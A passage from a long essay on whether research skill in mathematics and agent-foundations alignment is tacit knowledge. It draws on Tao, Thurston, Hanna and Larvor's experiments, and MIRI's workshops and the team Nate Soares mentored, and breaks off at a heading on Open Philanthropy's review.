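If the selection happens this way, Poincaré could not have written instructions for it, because he never observed himself doing it. However, he was recalling events from more than twenty-five years earlier. He also said that the feeling of certainty often misled him, and that he found this out only when he tried to write the proof. He believed that unconscious work was useless unless hard conscious work came first, and other people can at least see and imitate that conscious work.

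Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, describes the work less dramatically. In *On requests for career advice*, an old advice page for students, he writes that mathematics has remarkably few "Eureka!" moments, and that they don't magically appear for him either. Most problems take months, and much of that time goes on ruling out approaches that don't work.

*Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, describes Tao's view that intuition changes in three stages as a mathematician learns to write proofs. At the pre-rigorous stage, students learn informally, for instance by thinking of a derivative as a slope. At the rigorous stage, they learn to work from precise definitions, and too often throw away their earlier intuition. At the post-rigorous stage, they return to that intuition and use proof to correct it.

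A student might assume, for example, that any continuous curve has a slope at almost every point. In 1872, Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous curve that has no slope anywhere. A mathematician who knows this can still picture zooming in on a curve until it looks straight, but she has learned to check first that the curve allows it. She could learn where the picture fails from the proof, without an expert beside her.

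Tao suggests other ways to get this kind of correction alone. A student can delete one assumption from a standard lemma and see what goes wrong, or ask whether her method would also prove something she knows is false. But he does not think books and practice are enough. He says someone can solve a major problem after years of isolation, but only if she has first learned other mathematicians' techniques, intuition and context by talking to them.

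Proof gives much less feedback on whether a problem or definition was worth choosing. Avigad (2026) points out in *Mathematical Understanding* that writing down a definition can be a major achievement. His example is the complex zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann introduced in the nineteenth century. Number theorists say that it enabled Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin, in 1896, to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. A reader who checked the properties Riemann derived would not have learned how he knew the function was worth studying. Conceptual alignment researchers need the same kind of judgement when they propose a definition of an agent or a goal.

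Thurston's conjecture is one case where later events tested such a judgement. In 1993 he wrote that he was convinced someone would prove the general conjecture, but probably not by extending his own proof. Grigori Perelman proved it in papers posted in 2002 and 2003, using a very different method. This is the kind of independent check that Gourlay found missing, since Thurston published his prediction before someone else proved the conjecture. But this is one correct judgement by an exceptional mathematician, and it doesn't show whether he could have taught anyone else to make it.

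The online essay *a tale of two rigours* connects Tao's final stage with research taste. It says that the usual way to develop students' creative research ability is to pair them with mentors and hope they absorb something. It also names two books that try to convey such insights in writing, Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* and Donald Knuth's *Surreal Numbers*. The fact that mentoring is the usual method is weak evidence that nothing else would work, particularly if few people have tried to write such books.

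Seeing why a result holds is the ability that writing serves best. Avigad quotes Poincaré's remark that most people who study a proof want to know more than whether each step is correct. They want to know why the steps come in that order. Avigad illustrates the difference with an old fact about numbers. Since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², both are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². The same is true of any two such numbers, and a line of algebra proves it:

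(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out both sides, but it looks like a lucky accident. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1. The norm of *a* + *bi* is *a*² + *b*², so a number is a sum of two squares exactly when it is the norm of a Gaussian integer. A short calculation shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the result follows. In the example, 2 + *i* has norm 5 and 3 + 2*i* has norm 13. Their product is 4 + 7*i*, which has norm 4² + 7² = 65. This proof also explains why 65 is a sum of two squares in a second way. Replacing 3 + 2*i* with 3 − 2*i*, which has the same norm, gives the product 8 − *i*, and 8² + 1² = 65.

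The second proof is also a text, and a reader can learn from it why the result holds without meeting anyone. Avigad argues that understanding a proof is a set of abilities, including the ability to discover that proof and others like it. By that standard, the way to test whether the text has helped the reader understand the proof is to give them a related problem.

Readers can learn a way of thinking even from a paper that is hard to read. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in Tao's own frustrated notes from when he was younger. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by working through such papers, and eventually he sought them out. Tao argues that a proof written by a person usually keeps some "natural friction" where the author had trouble, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can see from this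 friction where to slow down, and he calls it one of the main ways a field passes on its tacit knowledge. He worries that AI tools may remove it, which would make proofs easy to read but hard to learn from.

If Tao is right, readers can pick up tacit knowledge from a text whose author never set out to teach it. But Tao was an extraordinary reader, as Maxwell was when he read Faraday. Authors could make this easier for other readers. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao told that year's International Congress of Mathematicians that mathematicians had in the past presented their results without emphasising the process. He suggested that they describe how they reached a result, including what did not work.

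### Hanna and Larvor's objection

Most of this evidence comes from a few famous mathematicians describing their own work. In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor object to using such quotations to show how mathematics is done, because experts can be wrong about what they are doing and disagree with each other. Thurston's essay has been cited more than 900 times across its four editions, but it was also a defence against a serious accusation. Hanna and Larvor therefore treat it as an argument about mathematical practice rather than a neutral description.

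Other mathematicians of similar standing hold different views. Thurston had written that formal proofs were "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being. Vladimir Voevodsky, also a Fields medallist, came to do his mathematics with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, so that he no longer went home worrying about mistakes. *Advice to a Young Mathematician* collects five mathematicians' answers to the question of what they would have liked to hear at the start of their careers, and its editors were surprised by how little the answers overlapped.

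Hanna and Larvor also report experiments. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein gave 112 mathematicians a short proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, which says that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof came from a book of proofs chosen for their beauty. The mathematicians rated how well each of twenty adjectives described it, and their answers fell into three groups:

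- One group rated it high on beauty, precision and usefulness, and low on intricacy.
- Another rated it high on usefulness and low on everything else.
- The remaining group rated it low on everything, especially beauty.

Most of the mathematicians rated the proof below the midpoint of the beauty scale. Neither their field nor their career stage explained the disagreement. When Inglis and Aberdein repeated the experiment, they told half the participants which book the proof came from. This made no difference to applied mathematicians' ratings, but pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof as more beautiful, on average, than those who did not.

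These results are some evidence against the view that apprentices absorb a single shared taste from their field, because people in the same area would then be expected to agree more. The effect of naming the book suggests that pure mathematicians do share a sense of what they are supposed to admire, but they may be deferring to the book's reputation rather than seeing the same quality in the proof. However, rating the beauty of a finished proof is a different task from choosing a problem, so two researchers could disagree about this proof and still agree about which conjectures deserve a year's work.

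In another experiment, Inglis and colleagues showed mathematicians an undergraduate-level proof that the integral of 1/*x* is ln *x* + *c* and asked whether it was valid. Of the 109 who completed the survey, 29 (27%) called it valid and 80 (73%) called it invalid, and those who rejected it gave three different reasons. This counts against the premise that any trained reader can check a mathematical text. Hanna and Larvor warn against reading too much into this result. Nobody knows how carefully the participants read the proof, and people are quick to accept an argument for something they already believe. Printed proofs also always have gaps, so those who accepted this one may have meant that they could turn it into a valid argument by supplying part of the proof themselves.

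Two studies of diagrams give more direct evidence that students learn things nobody officially teaches them. Many students accept some inferences from graphs, although the standard view is that a rigorous proof may not rely on a picture. They reject inferences that depend on an accurate drawing, such as reading off that *x* − sin *x* is always increasing, but many accept those that would still hold if the drawing were slightly distorted. For example, if they already know that the function is increasing, they will conclude from the picture that it crosses zero only once. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos ran the same test on professors and found much the same pattern, with slightly more than half accepting the second kind of inference. Hanna and Larvor infer that the professors are passing the distinction on to their students. But neither study followed anyone as they learned it, so the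 students might have picked it up from the drawings in their textbooks.

Hanna and Larvor say that the experiments looked for disagreement in fairly obscure places, and that mathematicians share the same standards in large areas of the subject. Their objection rules out generalising from Thurston to all of mathematics, but it does not show that his reports about his own fields are false. It would be strange to dismiss a topologist's statement that he learned things from conversation that he could not find in print.

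Hanna and Larvor also argue that, by its own logic, Thurston's defence applies only to pioneering research, where new ideas run ahead of the community's ability to judge them. That makes the essay a poor guide to school mathematics but a better one to agent foundations, where researchers are still proposing the basic definitions. Their other example of such research is the large new theory that Shinichi Mochizuki developed to prove the ABC conjecture. The few mathematicians who understand it are mostly his students or associates. Mathematicians have not agreed that the proof is correct, and some leading experts say it contains a serious gap. When only insiders claim to understand a theory, outsiders may lack tacit knowledge that they could gain only through contact with the insiders, or there may be less to understand than the insiders think.

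Thurston worked in geometric areas, where it is often hard to write a document that reflects how people think, but he had the impression that in some more algebraic or symbolic areas, the documents come much closer to containing the life of the field. Much of agent foundations consists of logic and probability, so a reader might get more from its papers than topologists got from his. But its background is no more standard than that of foliations was, and MIRI's readers had trouble with the motivation for the research, which symbols do little to explain.

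## MIRI's attempts to train researchers

Readers who misunderstood the motivation for MIRI's papers could also talk to the people who wrote them. MIRI had invited outsiders to do this since at least 2013, when Soares got his first result at one of its workshops. It also ran summer programmes and internships, and in 2022 Soares agreed to mentor a small team of newcomers. These efforts are the most direct evidence on whether theoretical skill in agent foundations passes from person to person, although nobody designed them to test this.

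### Workshops, summer programmes and hiring

In 2018, Nate Soares wrote that until recently MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician, and had wanted the people it hired to match its research taste very closely. He was announcing new research that he thought would depend less on such mathematicians. Researchers would build software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, and would get clear answers to questions such as whether their code passed its automatic checks or whether they had a proof. Soares thought this work gave newcomers more guidance than agent foundations did, so MIRI could relax its demands on taste somewhat. It now wanted people as capable as a very good Google programmer, and didn't require a doctorate or research experience.

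Soares also warned that many people find MIRI's outlook weird or silly. Some of them came to accept it after "months or years" of gradual exposure. He suggested that anyone who might react this way should start early, by reading certain books, going to workshops or spending time with people near MIRI. This slow exposure resembles an apprenticeship, but it could also persuade people of something false, and Soares mentioned the possibility that they "all got tricked".

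MIRI had separate programmes for engineers and mathematicians. Engineers could attend AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a four-and-a-half-day workshop that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques. Mathematicians could apply to the MIRI Summer Fellows Program or for an internship. In the summer of 2018, MIRI took 30 fellows and six interns. Shlegeris wrote in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that his recruiting work included handling the intake of workshop participants, teaching classes, doing most of the technical interviews for engineering jobs, and managing grants for people to spend three months studying machine learning.

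At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to hire about ten research staff over the next two years. By November 2018, its research staff had grown by two, according to MIRI (2018). It was also hiring for agent foundations, but "at a much slower pace", and generally chose people its staff had got to know through online discussion, visits or events such as the summer programme. A year later, MIRI (2019) reported that the increase had reached eight. A ninth person was due to join in February 2020, bringing the research team to 20.

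MIRI did not divide these hires into engineers and theorists, but its 2019 report named five recent or incoming staff and described their backgrounds or work.

| Recruit | What MIRI said about them | Closer to engineering or theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Kmett | Haskell programmer working on better programming languages | Engineering |
| Jeremy Schlatter | Software engineer, formerly at Google and OpenAI | Engineering |
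| Rafe Kennedy | Degree in physics and philosophy, then a data science startup and independent research on existential risk | Unclear |
| Seraphina Nix | Mathematics degree, with research on dark matter and machine learning | Unclear |
| Evan Hubinger | Pursuing his own plan for making sure that trained systems have the intended goals | Theory |

MIRI did not describe any of the five as an agent foundations hire. It said its hires and job trials typically came from the workshops for computer scientists, and it ran eight of these in 2019. So MIRI nearly met its hiring target, but much of the growth seems to have been in work that depended less on shared taste.

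Hubinger is the best candidate for a theorist who learned through contact with MIRI. In November 2018, MIRI listed a forthcoming paper by Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant (lead author on the logical induction paper) and three others. It came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and Garrabrant thought it as important an explanation of the key difficulties as *Embedded Agency*, which he had written with his MIRI colleague Abram Demski. But it is unclear whether Hubinger learned from working with Garrabrant or got to work with him because he was already good at this kind of research.

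In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much conceptual alignment research appears, one participant wrote that MIRI did not know how to produce new theorists efficiently. According to the participant, MIRI had tried internships and workshops, but the yields "just weren't that great" because the field had no agreed skills to teach. The comment included no numbers. MIRI was also hiring theorists slowly, so few of the 30 fellows of 2018 could have joined its staff, whatever they had learned.

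If the yields were poor, that may be partly because the programmes were short. Four and a half days may be too little time to pick up the skill by imitation. A single visit to a working laser could be enough for Collins's physicists because they could see where the capacitor went, but visitors to a theory workshop can't watch someone choose a definition in the same way.

The people with the skill were not getting the results they wanted either. Soares reported in 2019 that progress had been slower than he expected, and that he had spent a disappointing amount of time deconfusing himself. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI quoted his verdict from December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. This makes it harder to blame the lack of new theorists on a failure to pass on the skill,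 since students may learn everything the experts know and still produce little.

### Yudkowsky's attempt to replace himself

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was the most pessimistic about training others. In 2022 he wrote *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Three of its last items are about why the field has so few people who can do the work he thinks it needs.

He wrote that he had worked out the dangers without anyone persuading him of them. He called the ability to do this "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and said he did not know how to train it into others. He guessed that it was related to "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, and to refusing to play out scripts.

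He also didn't expect that paying brilliant people from other fields $5 million each would buy the ability. He thought many of them had made their names in fields where good results are quickly recognized, and might not do as well elsewhere. In his view, they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were, and funders couldn't judge their work without him "standing over their shoulders". He thought young and very talented people who had done the reading had a better chance than a random person, but still not a good chance.

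He also wrote that reading his list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that took the ability to write the list from scratch, without being prompted. He had tried "really really hard" to replace himself before his health got worse, yet he was still the one writing it.

Polanyi would have expected Yudkowsky to be unable to explain his own skill. But the ability could also be a rare talent, and Yudkowsky suggested that most geniuses lack it simply because it is rare. He did not say whom he had tried to train, for how long or by what methods, so his failure does little to show which explanation is right. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that other people had the knowledge but could not write it down comprehensibly.

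Training also can't help anyone pass Yudkowsky's test, because nobody can write the list unprompted after learning its contents from him. He suggested a fairer test. He was sure that some of his analysis was wrong, and he thought that finding and fixing the mistakes would take the same ability. But someone has to decide whether a proposed correction is right, and he believed that the field had no way to recognise real progress. A researcher might have the skill he was looking for and still fail because he disagreed with the correction.

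### The team Soares mentored

MIRI's most sustained attempt on record ran from September 2022 to September 2023. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a LessWrong dialogue about it. Kwa, a member of the team, answers questions from Bird Concept and Raemon, and three of his teammates add their own views.

The team started with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics. According to Kwa, nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only done MATS.

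They began by trying to characterise the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for when an AI system's capabilities carry over to new circumstances better than its alignment does. Later they tried to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Kwa said that most of the time they would examine a problem, decide it was intractable or not what they wanted, and drop it after a few days to a few months.

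Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day during one week in every six. If those were five-day weeks, this averages a little over three hours a week. That is a fair amount of a senior researcher's time, but the team could go five weeks without finding out that it was on the wrong track. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, which Soares said would be more of a burden on him. Barnett thought the team had often lost several months to work that Soares did not consider promising.

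Soares also kept most of his detailed models of the subject from them, because he thought these came close to insights that could make AI systems more capable. According to Kwa, Soares reasoned that the team members could do good work without the models if they were good at research, and that their chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing. They needed his approval to pass on what he did tell them. Since the project was meant to help them absorb his way of thinking, they found it hard to tell which of their own ideas were partly his, and Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything. A reply in the comments on *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, evidently from Soares, described the agreement differently, saying that he had made it with Hebbar and that the others owed their confidentiality to Hebbar and his judgement, not to Soares.

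The members disagreed about how well the year had gone.

Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with what the team produced and found the process frustrating. He thought the project had too few concrete problems and an unclear path to being useful, which left the team severely short of feedback. He went part-time in March. He did learn to think more concretely about cognition, which he described as the main skill Soares was trying to teach.

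Gillen's experience was strongly positive. He said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life, and he found the secrecy rules basically reasonable. He especially valued the last few months, when Soares looked at their research, pointed out where it was going wrong, and told them how to avoid similar mistakes. He found Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems odd, because much of the skill they were there to learn was turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem. But he agreed that the project had failed if its aim was to solve any part of alignment.

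In a brief account, Hebbar said he was still working on an idea from around the end of June that "definitely wouldn't have happened without Nate's mentorship". He too felt that he had a concrete enough problem, although it was far from formally defined. He said that working on such a problem depends on having a particular intuition, so one person can have enough sense of the problem to make progress but be unable to convey that sense to anyone else.

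Barnett described his view as between Kwa's and Gillen's. He was disappointed with the lack of results, but thought the team had gained knowledge that would be hard to get elsewhere, including a picture of the alignment problem that he didn't think people could really get from MIRI's published work. He could now partly predict why Soares would expect a proposal to fail. He remembered a marked change around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted and started trying to learn specific research methods, but he thought it was too late by then.

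These accounts are evidence that working with Soares taught the team something the texts had not. Kwa, for example, reported that Soares's original post on the sharp left turn had once seemed vague and confusing to him. After a year it seemed perfectly natural, though he was less than 80% confident that it was basically right. By then he had the background that Soares had assumed when writing it.

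However, someone could learn to understand Soares without learning to do good research. Barnett's predictions about which proposals will fail are useful only if they are correct, and nobody has yet been able to check. Barnett seemed aware of this, since he was stepping back to work out what he himself believed.

The team sent the dialogue to Soares after writing it, and he replied after skimming a small part. By his account, he had not set out to train anyone, and Hebbar had asked him to mentor a group of friends. Soares said he was happy to fund them but reluctant to give them much of his attention, so they compromised on occasional attention, which neither side was pleased with. He thought this explained many faults that would otherwise look like "unforced errors".

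Soares also remembered the complaint about concrete problems differently. Kwa had wanted to learn the abstract skills by studying the inside of a small language model, and Soares did not see how that would work. He told Kwa to go ahead if he felt he had something to learn from it, because he was trying to teach, among other things, how to follow your own curiosity and learn from the results. Kwa had thought Soares would approve of the two projects they discussed, and worked on them on and off for months before finding out that Soares had never been excited about them.

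### How to deconfuse a topic

The dialogue also contains an unusually explicit description of how deconfusion works in practice. According to Kwa, a big part of Soares's method was to alternate between two steps:

1. Find a pair of intuitions that are in tension, typically one that something is possible and one that it is impossible.
2. Explore concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the tension resolves.

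Kwa's clearest example came from another group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its researchers studied inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring what someone wants from their behaviour. Some theorems show that this is impossible in general. If a woman walks past a bakery every day, she may dislike cake, or she may love it and be bad at getting it, and her behaviour alone doesn't show which. Yet people routinely get a good idea of what others want by watching them. Both intuitions are well founded, and reconciling them means asking what people assume that the theorems leave out. Kwa had heard from the researcher Lawrence Chan that the group did something like this and soon moved on to ordinary theory and experiments. The MIRI team never reached that stage, and Kwa guessed that the Berkeley problem was simpler.

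He suggested, less confidently, that MIRI's work on decision theory might fit the pattern too. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1 million if she predicted you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. Whatever she has already put inside, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so a plausible principle of rational choice implies that you should take both. But people who follow this principle predictably leave with $1,000, while people who ignore it leave with $1 million. It seems that a rational person should not predictably do worse. According to Kwa, the resolution was that doing well by your own standards came to seem more important than following principles people had thought were rational.

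Kwa felt much more competent at working through cases than he had a year earlier. He thought this step was basically normal research, though harder than usual in agent foundations because there are so few examples of the systems in question, and that standard written advice on problem solving applied to it. But he said he never learned to find the tension and didn't really know how Soares did it. The intuitions other team members shared seemed to him "either dumb or inscrutable".

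One of the team's exercises shows where Kwa got stuck. In it, Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and does not swerve off it. Asher felt able to swerve, but could not have done so if the universe is deterministic. Soares's circle regards resolving this conflict as a traditional exercise. Kwa thought it was only a confusion about the word "could", and suspected it excited only people in a certain frame of mind.

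Kwa may have been right about the free will exercise, since noticing that a puzzle depends on the meaning of one word is often a good way to resolve it. But he did not sense that spelling out the meaning of "could" would lead anywhere, even though an agent choosing between actions needs some account of what it could do. The agent in MIRI's research guide that always outputs Two raises a similar puzzle. If Kwa did not see the significance of such puzzles after a year with Soares, it might be because the ability to see it is tacit and slow to acquire, because he lacked a talent for it, or because the puzzles matter less than MIRI thinks.

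Kwa also doubted that early deconfusion deserved much investment compared with collecting data. He argued that physicists could easily have discovered relativity if they had observed things like the drift of satellite clocks. The commenter aysja replied that people underestimate how hard it is to come up with a new concept, even with the facts in front of them. Darwin, for example, knew that breeders change animals by selecting them, but took more than a year to realize that nature does something similar. Kwa wrote that this changed his mind about the relativity example. The Darwin case also suggests that someone can be slow to find a new concept without lacking talent or a teacher.

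### Gillen's agent with a Bayes net

Gillen had more success turning a confusion into a problem. In one example, which he called fairly typical, he wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant.

In Solomonoff induction, a standard idealisation of learning, the agent considers every computer program that might be generating its observations. Each program is a separate, complete hypothesis about the world. If the agent's goal refers to something in one program and evidence then favours another, the new program may contain nothing for the goal to refer to.

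Gillen therefore gave his agent a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which, and with probabilities attached. Different models can share variables in such a net. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room warm, and its net has one variable for whether the heater is on and another for whether the room is warm. When the agent learns how heaters work, it can replace the heater variable with a detailed description of the fuel, flame and fan. The variable for the warm room stays in the net, so the goal keeps its meaning. Gillen said this worked in some cases, with complications he left out.

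Barnett then pointed out that the agent didn't seem able to plan to gather evidence. A simple example, which is not the team's, shows how this can happen. A prize is equally likely to be in the left box or the right box, and the agent may look inside one of them before it chooses. Looking raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 1. But to work this out, the agent has to predict that it will choose left if it learns the prize is there, and right otherwise. If its net contains the boxes but nothing about how it will make its later choice, it has to treat that choice as fixed. A fixed choice wins half the time whether or not the agent looks, so the agent sees no reason to look.

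To repair the model, the team had to make the agent represent its own future planning. Each time they proposed a patch and worked through it in a concrete case, something else broke. The agent can't work out in advance what its later self will decide, because that later self will know more. MIRI had already studied this problem under the name Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about an agent whose decisions you cannot predict in detail. Gillen came away with a much better understanding of this work and of logical induction, and more respect for both, because the team had unintentionally run into a reason for doing some of this research.

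He did not claim to have found anything new, and many of the agent's problems remained unsolved. But he had come to understand why the research was worth doing, which Soares said MIRI's readers often did not. He learned this mainly by building a model and watching it fail. The decisive objection came from Barnett, another newcomer, rather than from Soares.

Gillen found that the hardest part was making the model concrete. Potential problems felt small and easy to patch until he made a tiny version of the problem that he could work through on paper. He thought knowing more toy models and practicing with them more would have helped. His account of what he lacked is more specific than the one Kwa could give of how to find a tension, and it suggests that exercises could teach some of the skill.

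### Why the team produced so little

The year was a weak test of the idea that Soares's skill is tacit knowledge that people can learn through contact. Failure to pass on the skill would have counted against that idea if he had worked closely with the team every day and told them everything he knew.

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. Much of what the team did not know was relational tacit knowledge, which Soares could have shared but chose not to. Kwa thought the project would have been more likely to succeed with full access to Soares's models, but was not sure it would have. But Soares did try to teach his research methods, including how to find confusions worth resolving, so secrecy is a less convincing explanation of why Kwa never learned to find them.

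The reason for the secrecy also fits poorly with the view that MIRI's way of thinking is very hard to pass on. According to Kwa, the worry was that if the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, the mindset would spread through them to OpenAI and speed up its progress. This assumes people can pick up at least the useful parts secondhand from ordinary conversation. In the comments, a team member guessed there was a 15% chance that the mindset was useful in this way. If it was, the chance that it would spread was perhaps 15% if the team was careful and 50% if it talked to lots of people. The team's own year suggests that the mindset spreads more slowly than this, though a company might be able to use a particular idea without learning to think like Soares.

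The long gaps between meetings probably did more harm than the total time suggests. Gillen and Barnett both said the most useful learning came in the last few months, when the team understood what Soares wanted and he was correcting how they worked. Kwa thought Hebbar and Gillen had met with Soares more often, and those two spoke most warmly of the results. Both patterns would fit with the skill being passed on through close contact. But Hebbar thought he was naturally more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems, and people who enjoy a project may seek out more meetings.

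Poor communication made the contact the team did have with Soares less effective. Kwa and Barnett both said that Soares thinks in different terms from everyone else. He once criticised an alignment proposal by saying that someone could train Kwa to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, and Kwa would still be unable to beat grandmasters. He meant that training a system to have a property does not ensure that it learns the property well, but Kwa did not find the analogy helpful. Kwa also said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, which made the team less willing to voice disagreement. Gillen estimated that communication problems slowed the project by about a factor of two. A better explainer might have taught the same skill faster, so the team's difficulties don't show that the skill is inherently hard to explain.

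The members were also inexperienced. Kwa came to believe that general research experience "is a real thing", and that a problem in this area is useless unless it is both tractable and relevant. The team had abandoned several directions that were intractable or irrelevant, and he felt that they learned very little from them. He thought that people learning a skill should succeed at least half the time, and that the team had chosen problems far too hard for that. General research experience may itself be largely tacit, but students can acquire it in many fields without being taught by someone from MIRI.

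The team sometimes learned things from outsiders that the mentoring had not taught them. Late in the project, someone Kwa calls Buck, presumably Shlegeris, pointed out that their ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists to expect easy discoveries. Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard this sooner. He had joined partly because he hoped Soares understood dangers that everyone else was neglecting, but he found that the Alignment Research Center, a separate organisation, was already thinking about them. At least some of Soares's insights were therefore available to people who had not spent a year with him.

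Soares's team had no comparison group. Kwa thought it would have done worse without Soares, because nothing would have set it apart from other junior researchers, but no similar team tried working without him. Kwa felt he understood alignment much better than a year before, but warned that the whole field had gained more concrete research directions in the same period. Six people reading the same papers and meeting an ordinary supervisor every week might have learned as much.

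### MIRI's theory work from 2024 on

Soon afterwards, MIRI made policy change and communication with the public its top priority, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. It still supported some technical research.

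A few months later, in June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would part ways with it at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By August he had been out of work for just over a month and had not found funding. A reader of the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI would stop sponsoring the research that a pause was meant to allow time for.

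MIRI said it changed strategy because time was short. It did not claim that theorists are impossible to train, but a field that could produce them quickly would need less time. The break-up of the team also made it harder for anyone to learn from its members by working alongside them, whether or not that had been effective. Replying to a forum post by Roko about what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team wrote that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (2025), an employee said that, in their personal opinion, the agent foundations team had clearly been worthwhile at the time and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

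MIRI still trains newcomers, but in AI governance. For 2026, it advertised an eight-week fellowship with its Technical Governance Team, partly to find people to hire. In the first week, fellows choose a project of limited scope from a list or design their own. They spend the remaining seven weeks working on it with the team's guidance.

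## The view that talent or agreed standards are missing, not tacit skill

MIRI's trouble producing new theorists doesn't show that its researchers had a skill they couldn't put into words. The ability to do this research might be a talent nobody can pass on, the field might have no agreed skills to teach, or the researchers might share a set of opinions rather than a skill. These explanations differ in what they predict about learning from texts and from personal contact, and about how much experts will agree.

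### Rare talent

Yudkowsky came close to the talent explanation when he suggested that most geniuses lack the ability he was looking for because it is rare. On this view, the ability is real and people who have it do better research, but reading and mentoring cannot give it to anyone else. If so, we should find talented people who have never met an expert. A year with a mentor should not make someone better at finding definitions than an equally able person without one. Experts should usually recognise each other's good work, because they all have the ability needed to see it.

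If the ability depends on talent, a field should test as many people as it can and spend little time on each, whereas if the ability is tacit, the field should take on a few apprentices and keep them for years. If one person in a thousand has the talent, a programme that picks 30 people at random has about a 3% chance of including anyone who has it, however well it teaches them.

Soares's quick start at MIRI fits the talent explanation, since he had studied mostly alone and helped to find a new result within days of arriving. But any other outcome would fit it too, because a pupil's success or failure can always be put down to having or lacking talent. The explanation can be tested only if someone can identify the talented people before their training begins.

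### A field without a paradigm

The participant in the 2022 LessWrong discussion who called MIRI's yields disappointing argued that the field is preparadigmatic, meaning that it has no shared problems, methods or standards of success. The participant didn't blame the teachers or the students. In this view, machine learning students can look up what they need to know, but nobody can write a course for agent foundations because nobody knows which skills and knowledge a solution will require. For the same reason, employers have no standard set of skills to look for and universities have no doctorate to offer. The participant also thought that most people doing this kind of research believe most of the others are approaching it completely wrong.

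This explanation predicts that texts will fail to teach research for now but will start to work once the field has a paradigm, as textbooks did for calculus. It also predicts that people who work with a mentor will learn that mentor's approach, and that the pupils of different mentors will disagree about as much as the mentors do.

Another person in the discussion had noticed the same mutual disapproval on the forum but much less of it in academic papers on alignment. They blamed the forum for rewarding people who attack someone else's framework. If that is right, some of the disagreement comes from where people publish, not from the state of the field. Both comments are personal impressions and aren't based on any count.

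The participant saw one advantage in the lack of guidance, since newcomers who find their own way have shown they can do the job. Someone objected in reply that the lack of guidance also selects for people who have savings or happen to live near San Francisco.

Alignment research could both lack a paradigm and depend on tacit skill. The participant thought the real challenge was to train people to build their own paradigms, and knew of nobody who had done this at scale. Building a paradigm may itself be a tacit skill. But if the participant is right, the lack of a good textbook is not evidence that the skill is tacit, because nobody can write one yet.

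### Shared opinion

A sceptic doubts that alignment researchers have any special ability. People who work together for years come to find the same ideas natural and the same objections decisive, and this may feel like insight to them. Psychologists generally trust expert intuition only where experts get prompt and clear feedback. Theorists get such feedback on their proofs but rarely on their choice of definitions.

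If the sceptic is right, mentoring will make pupils agree more with their mentor without making them better at anything an outsider could score. Insiders will also agree with each other much more than with equally capable outsiders. The 2022 comment poses a problem for this view, because if most researchers think most of the others are wrong, they have no common opinion to mistake for skill. The sceptic would have to say that each mentor has a circle of people who share his opinions.

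| Explanation | Learning from texts | Learning from contact | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | Poor | Good, given enough time | High |
| Rare talent | Only the talented succeed | Adds nothing | High |
| No paradigm | Poor until the field has one | Pupils pick up one mentor's approach | Low |
| Shared opinion | Few outsiders find the texts convincing | Pupils come to agree with their mentor | High within a circle, low outside it |

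Expert agreement is a matter of degree, since even mathematicians disagree about short proofs.

### Open Philanthropy's review

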